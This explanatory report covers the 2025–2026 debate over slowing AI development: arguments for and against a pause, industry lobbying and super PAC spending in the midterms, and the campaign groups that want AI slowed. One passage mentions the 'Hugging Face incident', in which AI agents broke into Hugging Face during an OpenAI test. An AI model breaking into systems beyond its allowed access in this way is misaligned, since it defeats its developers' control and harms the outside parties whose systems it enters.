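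China's first reaction was hostile. According to Alberto, Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as an attempt to curb China's AI development. China is therefore unlikely to copy an American slowdown out of goodwill. It might still accept a deal that binds both sides, and Bostrom describes one. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced when dangerous systems became possible to build, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors could check that the biggest data centres were idle.

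### Could governments enforce a limit?

Kapoor and Narayanan compare limits on AI with the control of nuclear weapons, which took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Even that was made easier because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI has no such bottleneck because its core techniques are well known. To stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, a government would have to license new models and restrict downloadable ones. It would then face the same problem with the next powerful digital technology.

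Opponents of slowing AI cite encryption as a precedent. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, sought a way to read everyone's private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released his code. The courts and later administrations undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

Bostrom worries that countries that signed a pause might cheat through secret programmes, and that the apparatus for catching them could move the world in a totalitarian direction. A long pause might also last until ordinary computers could run dangerous models, and nobody could enforce it after that.

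The objection that enforcement would be too intrusive is much stronger against a permanent ban than against a year of slower development. To delay the first appearance of a dangerous capability, a government has to watch only the few companies with data centres large enough to train frontier models. Keeping the capability out of everyone's hands permanently would mean watching more and more places, because better algorithms let people train equally capable models on fewer chips.

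Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this distinction. They regard chip export controls as a modest measure and think that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. But they doubt that restrictions can keep a capability from the public for more than a few months.

### Open models and small firms

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that training produced, so anyone can download the model, change it and run it. Nobody can recall the copies, so a regulator who wants to keep a dangerous model from the public has to stop its release. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that governments would end up deciding what AI research people may share.

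Licensing can also favour large companies. A $5 million licence would take 10% of revenue from a company that earns $50 million, but 0.01% from one that earns $50 billion. Andreessen lists regulatory capture and monopolies among the enemies of techno-optimism, and he trusts free markets to prevent monopolies. Bostrom worries that a pause exempting national security would move AI work into the military, where the public sees less of it, and could make it easier for someone to seize power with the help of AI.

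Exempting smaller developers would solve most of the cost problem. But it would not help smaller developers whose open-weight models come close to the frontier, because a safety regulator would most want to examine those models.

Moving fast can concentrate power too. Alberto observes that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, already dominate frontier AI, and reached that position with few federal limits on what they could build. One critic of Bostrom's paper fears that powerful people will build AI that obeys only them and use it to rule everyone else. Slowing down would give legislatures more time to decide who may control such systems, though it would not prevent this outcome.

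### AI as normal technology

Kapoor and Narayanan oppose most limits on AI development, yet they are not accelerationists. They think governments must regulate high-stakes uses of AI, and they do not expect it to transform the economy soon. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world.

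"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people to use those products. Inventions can come quickly, but the later steps depend on how fast organisations change. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until they redesigned their factories around production lines.

Safety concerns slow adoption further, and past failures give hospitals good reason to be slow. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis.

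Their figures on use are now old, but they show that people can have access to AI and still use it little. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, yet they used it for at most 3.5% of working hours. This weakens Andreessen's argument, because if hospitals and firms are still learning to use existing models, delaying the next one by a year may cause fewer deaths and less lost growth than he supposes.

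Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that slow adoption does not protect anyone from attackers, because a criminal can use a new model without reorganising a company. Their answer is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. When computer worms began to spread across the internet, people paid researchers to report flaws, tested software automatically and repaired it faster, rather than restricting access to computers. Against biological attacks, they recommend screening orders for synthetic biology products and tracking dangerous materials. These defences help whether or not the attacker used AI. In a talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan summed up their policy advice as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion."

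The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with them about jobs but not about danger. He argues that AI models develop abilities their developers did not expect, and that this justifies extraordinary government action, including bans on selling some products. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens also thinks they are probably closer to right about the labour market, but considers jobs the wrong question, since AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

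In their reply to Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan set out three signs that a government measure is extraordinary:

- it responds to harm that people expect but have not yet seen;
- it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm;
- it bypasses the normal process of lawmaking.

A measure that shows more of these signs needs a stronger case. They ask supporters of such measures to say where they would stop.

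But resilience depends on competent government, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is not known for competence. Schools, hospitals and power grids still have weak defences. If attackers can get a new capability within months and a hospital needs years to replace its software, the hospital would benefit from slower AI development. Resilience and slower development may therefore work better together than either does alone.

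Kapoor and Narayanan wrote this reply in 2026, before the Hugging Face incident. They were concerned that the government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which they saw as an example of state control over AI. They also called that year's industry efforts to help defenders, such as Project Glasswing, important but insufficient.

The incident fits poorly with Kapoor and Narayanan's view that AI's risks come mainly from deployment rather than development. The break-in happened during one of OpenAI's own tests, so slow adoption by customers could not have protected anyone. Better defences at Hugging Face might have kept the agents out, as Kapoor and Narayanan would expect, but stricter isolation at OpenAI might also have worked, and that is a limit on how a company develops its models.

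## How do investors and companies that want speed organise, and what did their election money buy?

Marc Andreessen has also spent heavily to support his case against slowing AI. His venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, registered to lobby the US government for the first time in 2023 and spent $120,000 in three months, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). By the end of April 2026, he and his co-founder, Ben Horowitz, had given $50 million to Leading the Future, a network of political groups that supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI.

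Investors like these provide most of the accelerator coalition's election money, while chip makers, cloud companies and trade associations do more of the lobbying. The coalition also has allies in the White House.

### Lobbying in Washington

Organisations that lobby the federal government must regularly report their spending. From July to September 2026, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each reported spending more than in any earlier quarter. The table compares those sums with earlier ones, using figures from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026), PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025) and the 2023 Axios report.

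| Company | Earlier spending | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | $1.8 million (July to September 2023) | $3.1 million |
| Nvidia | $640,000 (all of 2024) | $2.15 million |
| Anthropic | At least $50,000 (July to September 2023) | $2.11 million |
| OpenAI | $380,000 (all of 2023) | $1.53 million |

The older technology companies have lobbied on this scale for years. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, and Microsoft has spent at least $2 million in every quarter since 2021.

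The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, puts the quarter's lobbying total for Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI at $7.5 million, although the three reported sums add up to only $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods. Nvidia reports under the tax law definition of lobbying, while the other two use the definition in the lobbying law. Each company's trend is therefore more reliable than a comparison between Nvidia and the others. Nvidia's spending rose from $640,000 in 2024 to $6 million in 2025, and was slightly above $6 million in just the first nine months of 2026.

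Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, complained that "all the money" was on the side of no regulation. This is an exaggeration, because Anthropic supports some rules and spends more on lobbying than OpenAI. Anthropic spent about $5.6 million from January to September and OpenAI about $3.8 million, if the half-year sums in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) are added to those in the table. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that companies must list the bills they lobbied on, but not which parts they support. The totals alone therefore don't show how much money went into speeding AI up.

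Companies also lobby for government support. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said they were seeking supportive industrial policy as much as they were trying to deter regulation. OpenAI's contacts with the government covered cybersecurity tests for its most advanced models and protection from antitrust law when competitors share information.

Trade associations oppose bills on behalf of many companies at once. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) claims that the federal government would gain about $600 billion by 2035 if Congress overrode state AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA's chief economist expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. If firms adopt AI slowly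 for reasons other than state laws, as Kapoor and Narayanan argue, much of the gain would not appear. CCIA also fights state bills. In May 2026, it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. TechNet and Chamber of Progress, two other technology trade groups, also lobby on state and federal AI bills.

The White House also wants a single, light national standard, but its relations with the coalition have been uneven. Leading the Future annoyed the White House in 2025 by announcing that it would support candidates from both parties. Trump's allies later backed a separate pro-AI group that planned to spend $100 million on the midterm elections, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave money to Leading the Future and also donated $25 million to Trump's political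 committee, as The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman donates $25 million to Trump's MAGA Inc* reports. The administration does not always favour fast releases. In June 2026 the government halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model because of cybersecurity concerns.

### A method from the crypto industry

The AI investors took their election strategy from Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry funds. A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Fairshake raises a very large fund, spends heavily against a few candidates who support rules the industry dislikes, and helps allies and potential allies in both parties.

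The size of the fund matters even if most of it is never spent. Spending $8 million in each of the 435 House districts would cost almost $3.5 billion, which no AI group can afford. But a legislator who has watched one colleague lose doesn't know who the group will target next, and may decide that an AI bill isn't worth the risk. This works only if legislators believe that the group will spend against them and that the spending will hurt their chances of re-election.

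The advertisements need not mention the industry. American Mission, the Republican arm of Leading the Future, spent about $372,000 showing an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Texas candidate, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). It didn't mention AI, and Gober won his primary. *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, a post on an online forum, reports that most advertising from the AI groups is about subjects like healthcare, the cost of living and corruption. Voters may not know why a group with AI money cares about the race, but the legislators it wants to impress do.

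The method did not work well for the crypto industry itself in 2026. Fairshake spent $166 million over the election cycle. Sherrod Brown won his Senate race in Ohio despite an effort by crypto interests to defeat him. The American Prospect's *Your guide to how election night will unfold* reports that they put $55 million into that effort to punish Senate Democrats for voting down a bill the industry wanted.

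### Leading the Future

Leading the Future registered as a super PAC in August 2025. Zac Moffatt, a Republican digital strategist, runs it with Josh Vlasto, a former spokesman for Fairshake, according to HR NEWS (2026), in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*. The network has four main parts:

- Leading the Future, the main super PAC, collects donations and passes money on;
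- Think Big supports and attacks candidates in Democratic races;
- American Mission does the same in Republican races;
- Build American AI, a non-profit, campaigns for the AI industry with the general public.

By April 2026 the main super PAC had given $10 million each to Think Big and American Mission and had bought no election advertisements itself. Build American AI does not have to name its donors. It has paid lifestyle influencers to promote the American AI industry, and some of the campaign presented Chinese AI as a threat.

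Published figures for the size of the fund differ widely. The network announced in April that it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The main super PAC's filings show much less, about $50 million in 2025 and another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026. The larger figure covers the affiliated groups and may also include pledges. The watchdog Campaign Legal Center counts $125 million from the donors it names, but this probably includes the same money twice, because it lists $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz as well as $25 million from each of the firm's two founders. A total of about $75 million is also consistent with the network's finances at the end of the campaign, when it had spent at least $54 million and had just over $20 million left.

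Nearly all of the main super PAC's money appears to have come from two pairs of donors, with $50 million from Andreessen and Horowitz and $25 million from Brockman and his wife Anna. The AI company Perplexity added $100,000. The two pairs' $75 million alone is more than Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI would spend on lobbying in three years at their record rate.

It is harder to find out who received the super PACs' money than who gave it. Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* (2026), which the watchdog sent to the Federal Election Commission in May, accuses Think Big and American Mission of illegally hiding the recipients. 96.8% of Think Big's spending had gone to Lantern Production Consultants, and 94.4% of American Mission's had gone to Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies were registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025, give mail centres in Nevada as their addresses and have no website.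 American Mission reported paying Summit Ridge for television advertisements, text messages, consulting and even banking fees.

Campaign Legal Center concludes that the two companies only pass payments on to the firms that do the work. If that is right, the super PACs broke the law by not naming those firms. But the commission needs four members to open a formal investigation or punish anyone, and NOTUS reported in May, in an article about a similar complaint, that the commission had lacked enough members for more than a year. It therefore could not decide whether the accusation was true before people voted.

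### Public First and Guardrails Alliance

Public First is the main opponent of Leading the Future and has a similar structure. It consists of a non-profit, Public First Action, and three super PACs, one for each party and one for both. According to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026), Public First asks candidates where they stand on transparency, child protection and AI's effects on work.

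Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and a similar sum in July. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that the non-profit had raised $80 million by the autumn, half of it from Anthropic. Dario Amodei gave the network $1 million of his own money. Brad Carson, one of its founders, says employees of Anthropic's rivals have donated too, but the public can't check this because the non-profit doesn't disclose its donors.

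Public First Action may spend Anthropic's money on education and public awareness but not on elections. But if Anthropic pays for a public awareness campaign that the group would have run anyway, that frees other donors' money for elections. Public First Action passed nearly $10 million to an affiliated super PAC in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), but outsiders can't see which donors that money came from.

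The two networks are closer on policy than their advertising suggests. Both promote AI and get most of their money from people in technology. According to an article on the website of Rep. Lieu, a California Democrat, Leading the Future supported the final version of New York's RAISE Act, which sets safety requirements for developers of the most capable models. By then, the governor had persuaded lawmakers to weaken the act's reporting requirements and penalties. Public First has fought attempts to override state laws, although Carson would accept overriding them as part of a comprehensive federal law.

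Guardrails Alliance is much smaller. Democratic organisers founded it in 2026 with the support of technology workers, and in July it had nearly $400,000 in the bank. It wants strong safety rules and protection for workers, and it opposes what it regards as attempts by AI billionaires to buy elections. Because it doesn't depend on an AI company for money, it can be hostile to the whole industry more easily than Public First can.

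### The Bores primary

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as the opponent to punish. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, had helped write the RAISE Act and had pushed for a tougher version than the one that became law. In 2026 he ran for the Manhattan congressional seat that Jerry Nadler, a Democrat, was giving up. The district votes so heavily Democratic that the party's June primary would in effect decide the election.

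Think Big spent about $8 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge's analysis of federal records puts the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. On 23 June Bores lost to another Democrat, Micah Lasher.

The candidate Leading the Future opposed lost, but the winner, Lasher, supported similar policies. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, campaigned on AI safety and supported a moratorium on building data centres. The losing side also spent nearly twice as much as the other, which makes it hard to argue that the money decided the race.

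Some people think the attack helped Bores. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for the AI safety group Encode, says in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Calvin is on Bores's side of the argument, and he leaves out the $15 million. The attacks and the advertising for Bores both made him better known, and the result doesn't show how much each helped.

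OpenAI employees also criticised Brockman's gift to Leading the Future as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation, though he said he had given in a personal capacity. They warned on the company's internal messaging system that the gift was damaging OpenAI's reputation and could drive talented staff to Anthropic, according to Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك* (2026).

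Lovely (2026) reports in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer showed staff a draft blog post about political groups on 1 June. The published version stated that no outside political group spoke for OpenAI. Ten days after it appeared, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told employees that he felt terrible about the distraction. He wrote that he and his wife had given $25 million and "have no plans to donate more at this time". They had planned to give another $25 million. Stan (2026) quotes the message in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. It became public only at the end of September.

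NDTV Profit describes Brockman's decision as a response to staff anger after the Bores race. But if OpenAI published the post soon after showing it to staff, he wrote his message before the primary vote. The second gift was also overdue by then, since Leading the Future had said it would arrive in the first quarter of 2026. Brockman apologised to staff, so their pressure clearly mattered to him, but he may already have been hesitating.

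In July a group of OpenAI employees said they would give more than $200,000 to Guardrails Alliance. In October Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor Leading the Future had named, said he would not give to it again. Sam Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future had spent $8 million defeating Bores, but over the same months it missed out on a gift three times that size.

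### The November results

Democrats did very well in the elections of 3 November 2026, and both AI networks backed many winners. The figures in the table are from NDTV Profit, which reported them while two of the races Leading the Future had entered were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
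| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates who won | 41 | 10 |
| Share who won | 85% | 59% |

The spending figures add up to $117 million, but Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, counted only $79 million in House and Senate races. State elections explain some of the difference. Public First may also have included public campaigns that do not count as election spending under federal rules.

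Leading the Future's higher win rate is not evidence that it had more influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. A group can easily reach a similar record by choosing likely winners. As a hypothetical example, suppose a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning without its help, and eight who each have a 40% chance. It can expect about 41 winners out of 48 (40 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.4 = 41.2) even if its money changes no votes.

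Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to general-election races that either party could win. He published this figure five days before the election, so it leaves out the last payments, but the networks had plainly avoided the races that would decide control of Congress. Campaign finance observers told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI was.

Some of this has another explanation. The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, mostly on races where the outcome was in doubt. In a district that one party always wins, the primary decides who goes to Congress. Few people vote in primaries, so advertising can also make more difference. Leading the Future told reporters that primary spending was a better way to make candidates known and to shape their views on AI, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.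 For example, the group spent more than $1 million to help Melissa Bean win a Democratic primary in Illinois against several candidates to her left.

The money may therefore have helped to decide the primary even where the seat was safe in November. Counting winners, as both networks do, doesn't properly measure influence. Researchers would have to estimate how each candidate would have done without the money, starting with the primaries.

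Leading the Future's candidate lost the competitive November race on which the group spent the most. It supported Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Reports differ on how much was spent. The most complete figure, from Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, is $4.8 million from two super PACs linked to the network, including a new group called Building the Future. NDTV Profit attributes more than $4.1 million to Leading the Future, while Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports over $2 million from American Mission alone.

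American Mission also spent more than $500,000 each on Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. Both won their primaries with its support but lost in November. Public First's Republican candidates did badly too, so the losses may have had more to do with a bad year for Republicans than with either network's position on AI.

Public First had more success with Democrats. It spent more than $1.6 million on Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won her primary in North Carolina. It also helped elect Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who had each written a major state AI law. Guardrails Alliance gave $300,000 to support Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who beat the California congressman Jimmy Gomez. It also campaigned against Gomez and Flint.

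### Voters and lawmakers

In the NBC exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their choice. The second figure is harder to interpret. The question combined two subjects, so the 56% includes people who were worried about their electricity bills and had no opinion on frontier models. People may also call an issue important when a pollster asks about it but still care more about other issues. Polls before the election suggested that voters did not rank AI high among the issues that would decide their vote.

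Still, the public mood makes it harder to frighten legislators with money. Alex Jacquez, who advised President Biden and now works for the progressive group Groundwork Collective, thinks members of Congress will fear voters who want AI rules more than they fear pro-AI spending. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, another critic of the industry, says Leading the Future set out to intimidate lawmakers into avoiding AI safety altogether. If this worked, there would be little evidence of it, because lawmakers seldom announce that they have dropped an idea for a bill.

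Election spending did not buy dependable allies either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and then supported state AI regulations that the network's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails after winning. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 in support, was closer to the network's position and stressed American innovation and competitiveness.

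Leading the Future may not need many dependable allies in Congress, because blocking a law is easier than passing one. A federal law needs a majority in the House, usually 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. So 41 senators can usually stop a strict AI law, and a smaller group can win concessions if its votes are needed. Jesse Hunt, the network's spokesman, pointed to the 60-vote requirement after the election.

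But Leading the Future also wants Congress to pass a single national set of AI rules that would override state rules. That law would need the same 60 votes, and Public First can help block it. If neither side gets a federal law, AI companies avoid strict national rules but still have to comply with state ones, including the RAISE Act, which Bores helped write.

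## Which campaign groups want AI slowed, and how do they work?

Most campaign groups that want slower AI have far less money than Public First and don't spend it on candidates. They collect signatures, brief legislators, march and advertise. Some want to stop AI development altogether. Other groups want chatbot companies held legally liable when their products harm children, and have no view on how soon new models should be released.

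### What the groups ask for

PauseAI asks governments to pause the development of advanced general-purpose AI, eventually under a binding international treaty. Two of its leaders, da Rui and Fournes, write in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that a movement needs one clear demand, and that they would support a different measure if it were better at preventing catastrophe. Stop AI wants to end the industry permanently, according to SFist's *A 'Stop the AI Race' Rally and Protest Planned Saturday* (2026). MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, also wants a worldwide halt but concentrates on policy proposals.

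The Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety, ControlAI and Encode want binding safety rules for companies that build the most capable models. The Future of Life Institute also belongs to the first category, because it has called for a pause and for a ban on superintelligence.

Other groups want companies and governments to answer for harm AI is already causing. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) defends privacy and civil liberties, and the consumer group Public Citizen and the Tech Oversight Project campaign against the power of large companies. Lau and colleagues report that after the November 2026 elections, the Tech Oversight Project urged Democrats to question technology executives at hearings and pass laws on social media, AI and data centres.

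Conservative and religious groups mostly want to protect children, work and faith. Mint's *MAGA is divided over the promise and perils of AI* separates their practical objections from their spiritual ones. The practical objections are that AI will put working-class Americans out of work and draw teenagers into manipulative relationships with chatbots. The spiritual objection is to what Senator Josh Hawley calls transhumanism, the belief, which he attributes to the technology elite, that people should use AI to enhance their bodies and minds. People who object on spiritual grounds may oppose even an AI system that passes every safety test.

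Not every conservative group wants slower AI. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) describes Alliance for a Better Future as a pro-AI group and an ally of Leading the Future. The Alliance spent about $2 million on three Republican Senate candidates, all of whom lost.

### Staff and money

Some groups publish more detail about their finances than others. The table's figures come from PauseAI's leaders, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), a Future of Life Institute press release, *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), and Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*. The British costs come from Miller, who runs PauseAI UK.

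| Group | Size | Money | Main known funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | More than 35 full-time staff | Up to $8 million for one advertising campaign in 2026 | Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum |
| PauseAI | National groups in more than 15 countries | Under $600,000 in total from 2023 to mid-2026 | Future of Life Institute |
| PauseAI UK | A small staff and volunteers | About £100,000 a year | PauseAI's global organisation |
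| Pull the Plug (UK) | About 300 members | Not published | An anonymous person who works in the AI industry |

Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021. The institute's advertising campaign alone could cost 13 times as much as PauseAI had spent in three years. PauseAI expected to run out of money in October 2026. Its leaders wanted $300,000 a year to keep it running and about $1 million to grow as planned, partly so that it would never again be "one grant away from closing". PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leaders.

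Foundations fund many of the groups that work on AI's present harms. In Europe, 20 funders have given €13.6 million to public-interest organisations in 27 countries since 2020, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*. That is far more than PauseAI has received, but it averages about €500,000 per country over several years.

### Three open letters

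An open letter takes little work to produce, and well-known signatories can put an unfamiliar demand in the news within a day. The Future of Life Institute published the best-known one in March 2023. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*. No major laboratory paused, and one signatory, Elon Musk, later founded a new laboratory, xAI. The letter inspired the name of PauseAI, which the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in May 2023.

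In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement made the subject respectable, and critics of the companies have quoted it against them ever since. The executives could sign it easily because it didn't require them to do anything, but it also contained no policy for legislators to vote on.

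The third letter, from October 2025, again made a demand, and a much larger one than the first letter's. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Hinton and Bengio signed, and the Future of Life Institute also recruited signatories from well outside the field. The first signatories included the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, five Nobel laureates and the actor Stephen Fry. No government has adopted the ban, but the institute brought several of the signatories into the coalition it built a few months later.

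Letters have since become a common tactic, and AI employees published one in July 2026. The campaign organisation Ekō has turned a list of principles into a mass petition, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), and promises to deliver the signatures to policymakers and company executives.

### Why persuading a legislator may not be enough

At PauseAI's conference in the European Parliament in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, an MEP, told the organisers that she agreed with them but needed more public support. Da Rui and Fournes base their strategy on this problem. A good briefing can convince a politician that the risk is real, but she still has to oppose an industry that her government is trying to attract, and none of her voters has asked her to. They therefore leave most of the briefing to groups like ControlAI and focus on building public support.

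The campaigners' main tool is Activoice, software that helps supporters email a personalised message to a representative in under a minute. A campaign around an AI summit in India produced thousands of emails in 14 countries. PauseAI argues that politicians count such messages and don't mind if they are badly written. That may be right, but a message sent so quickly is weaker evidence that the sender will remember the issue at an election.

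PauseAI's national groups brief politicians. The German group has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes how the British group proposed a parliamentary debate on AI safety, held in December 2025, then sent a memo to every member of parliament and drafted some of the speeches. The group hoped these contacts would help when it proposed amendments to a cybersecurity bill. American groups also help write bills. Encode and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

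EPIC relies more on lawyers. Its director, Alan Butler, used to run its litigation, and the Supreme Court cited his brief when it ruled that police need a warrant to search a mobile phone. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) covers his work during a year of federal attempts to override state AI laws. EPIC responded to the White House's legislative framework on the day it appeared and later sent formal comments to the Federal Trade Commission. Each time, it argued about who has the power to override a state law, which did not require forecasting what AI will be able to do.

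Campaigners use polls to show politicians that their demands are safe to support. The Future of Life Institute found that 83% of Americans agreed that "Humanity must remain in control of AI". Few people would disagree with that, and agreeing doesn't commit anyone to accepting slower development or higher prices. A finding by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing experts who work on AI safety, is less convenient for campaigners. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the group found that the public ranks existential risk (the risk that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its future) lowest among its worries about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships.

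This helps to explain the groups' advertising. The institute's $8 million campaign, "Protect What's Human", ran in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina and was aimed at people who already felt AI's effects. PauseAI's campaign, "AI is not just coming for your job", starts with employment and moves on to catastrophe.

Protests have grown since 2023, when a handful of people came to PauseAI's first one. In February 2026 about 300 people marched past AI companies' offices in London, and Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports that hundreds joined another march in the city that November. News events seem to bring in volunteers faster than the groups' own recruiting does. Before the summer of 2026, about 200 people a month applied to volunteer for PauseAI. Sign-ups rose to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face incident, and to 681 in the week in September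 when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that superintelligent AI could kill everyone.

### From a broken promise to a tested model

In June 2025, PauseAI protested with a few dozen people outside Google DeepMind's London office, accusing Google of breaking a promise it had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google and other companies had promised to report publicly on the risks of their most capable models and to explain what part outsiders such as governments had played in testing them. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, it did not publish a safety report.

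It then took the complaint to parliament. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter to Google DeepMind. Press coverage of the letter first established that Google had not let the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, examine Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release. Da Rui and Fournes point out that Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro a couple of months later.

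The campaign clearly revealed a fact that Google had not volunteered, and the timing is consistent with it having prompted Google to offer early access to its next model. Google might have offered this access anyway, since it already had a relationship with the institute and rivals were also submitting models for testing. The campaign asked Google to keep a promise it had already made, which is much easier to grant than a pause. Early testing can delay a release if the testers find something serious, but it doesn't limit training.

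Stop the AI Race demands only that the chief executive of every AI laboratory publicly commit to pausing if every other laboratory does the same. It made this demand at a protest outside Google DeepMind in September 2025. The group claims some success, saying that Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, said in January 2026 that he would be open to such a pause. SFist objects that the condition would also require every Chinese company to agree. Hassabis could therefore agree without expecting to have to pause.

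### Where the groups split

Stop AI grew out of a dispute over tactics within PauseAI. Its founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, were PauseAI members who wanted to use civil disobedience. "I kicked them out," Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, told Goldman. Stop AI later blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. It is also hostile to other people who fear extinction from AI. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes a Stop AI protester who climbed on stage at an effective altruism conference and called the chair of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust a murderer. Another protester shouted at an event with Bengio.

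An older disagreement divides the groups that fear extinction from those that oppose present harms. A campaign about biased software looks like a distraction to people who think AI may kill everyone within a few years. For those who think people are already losing jobs and privacy to AI, talk of extinction can look like free advertising for the companies, because it makes their products sound powerful.

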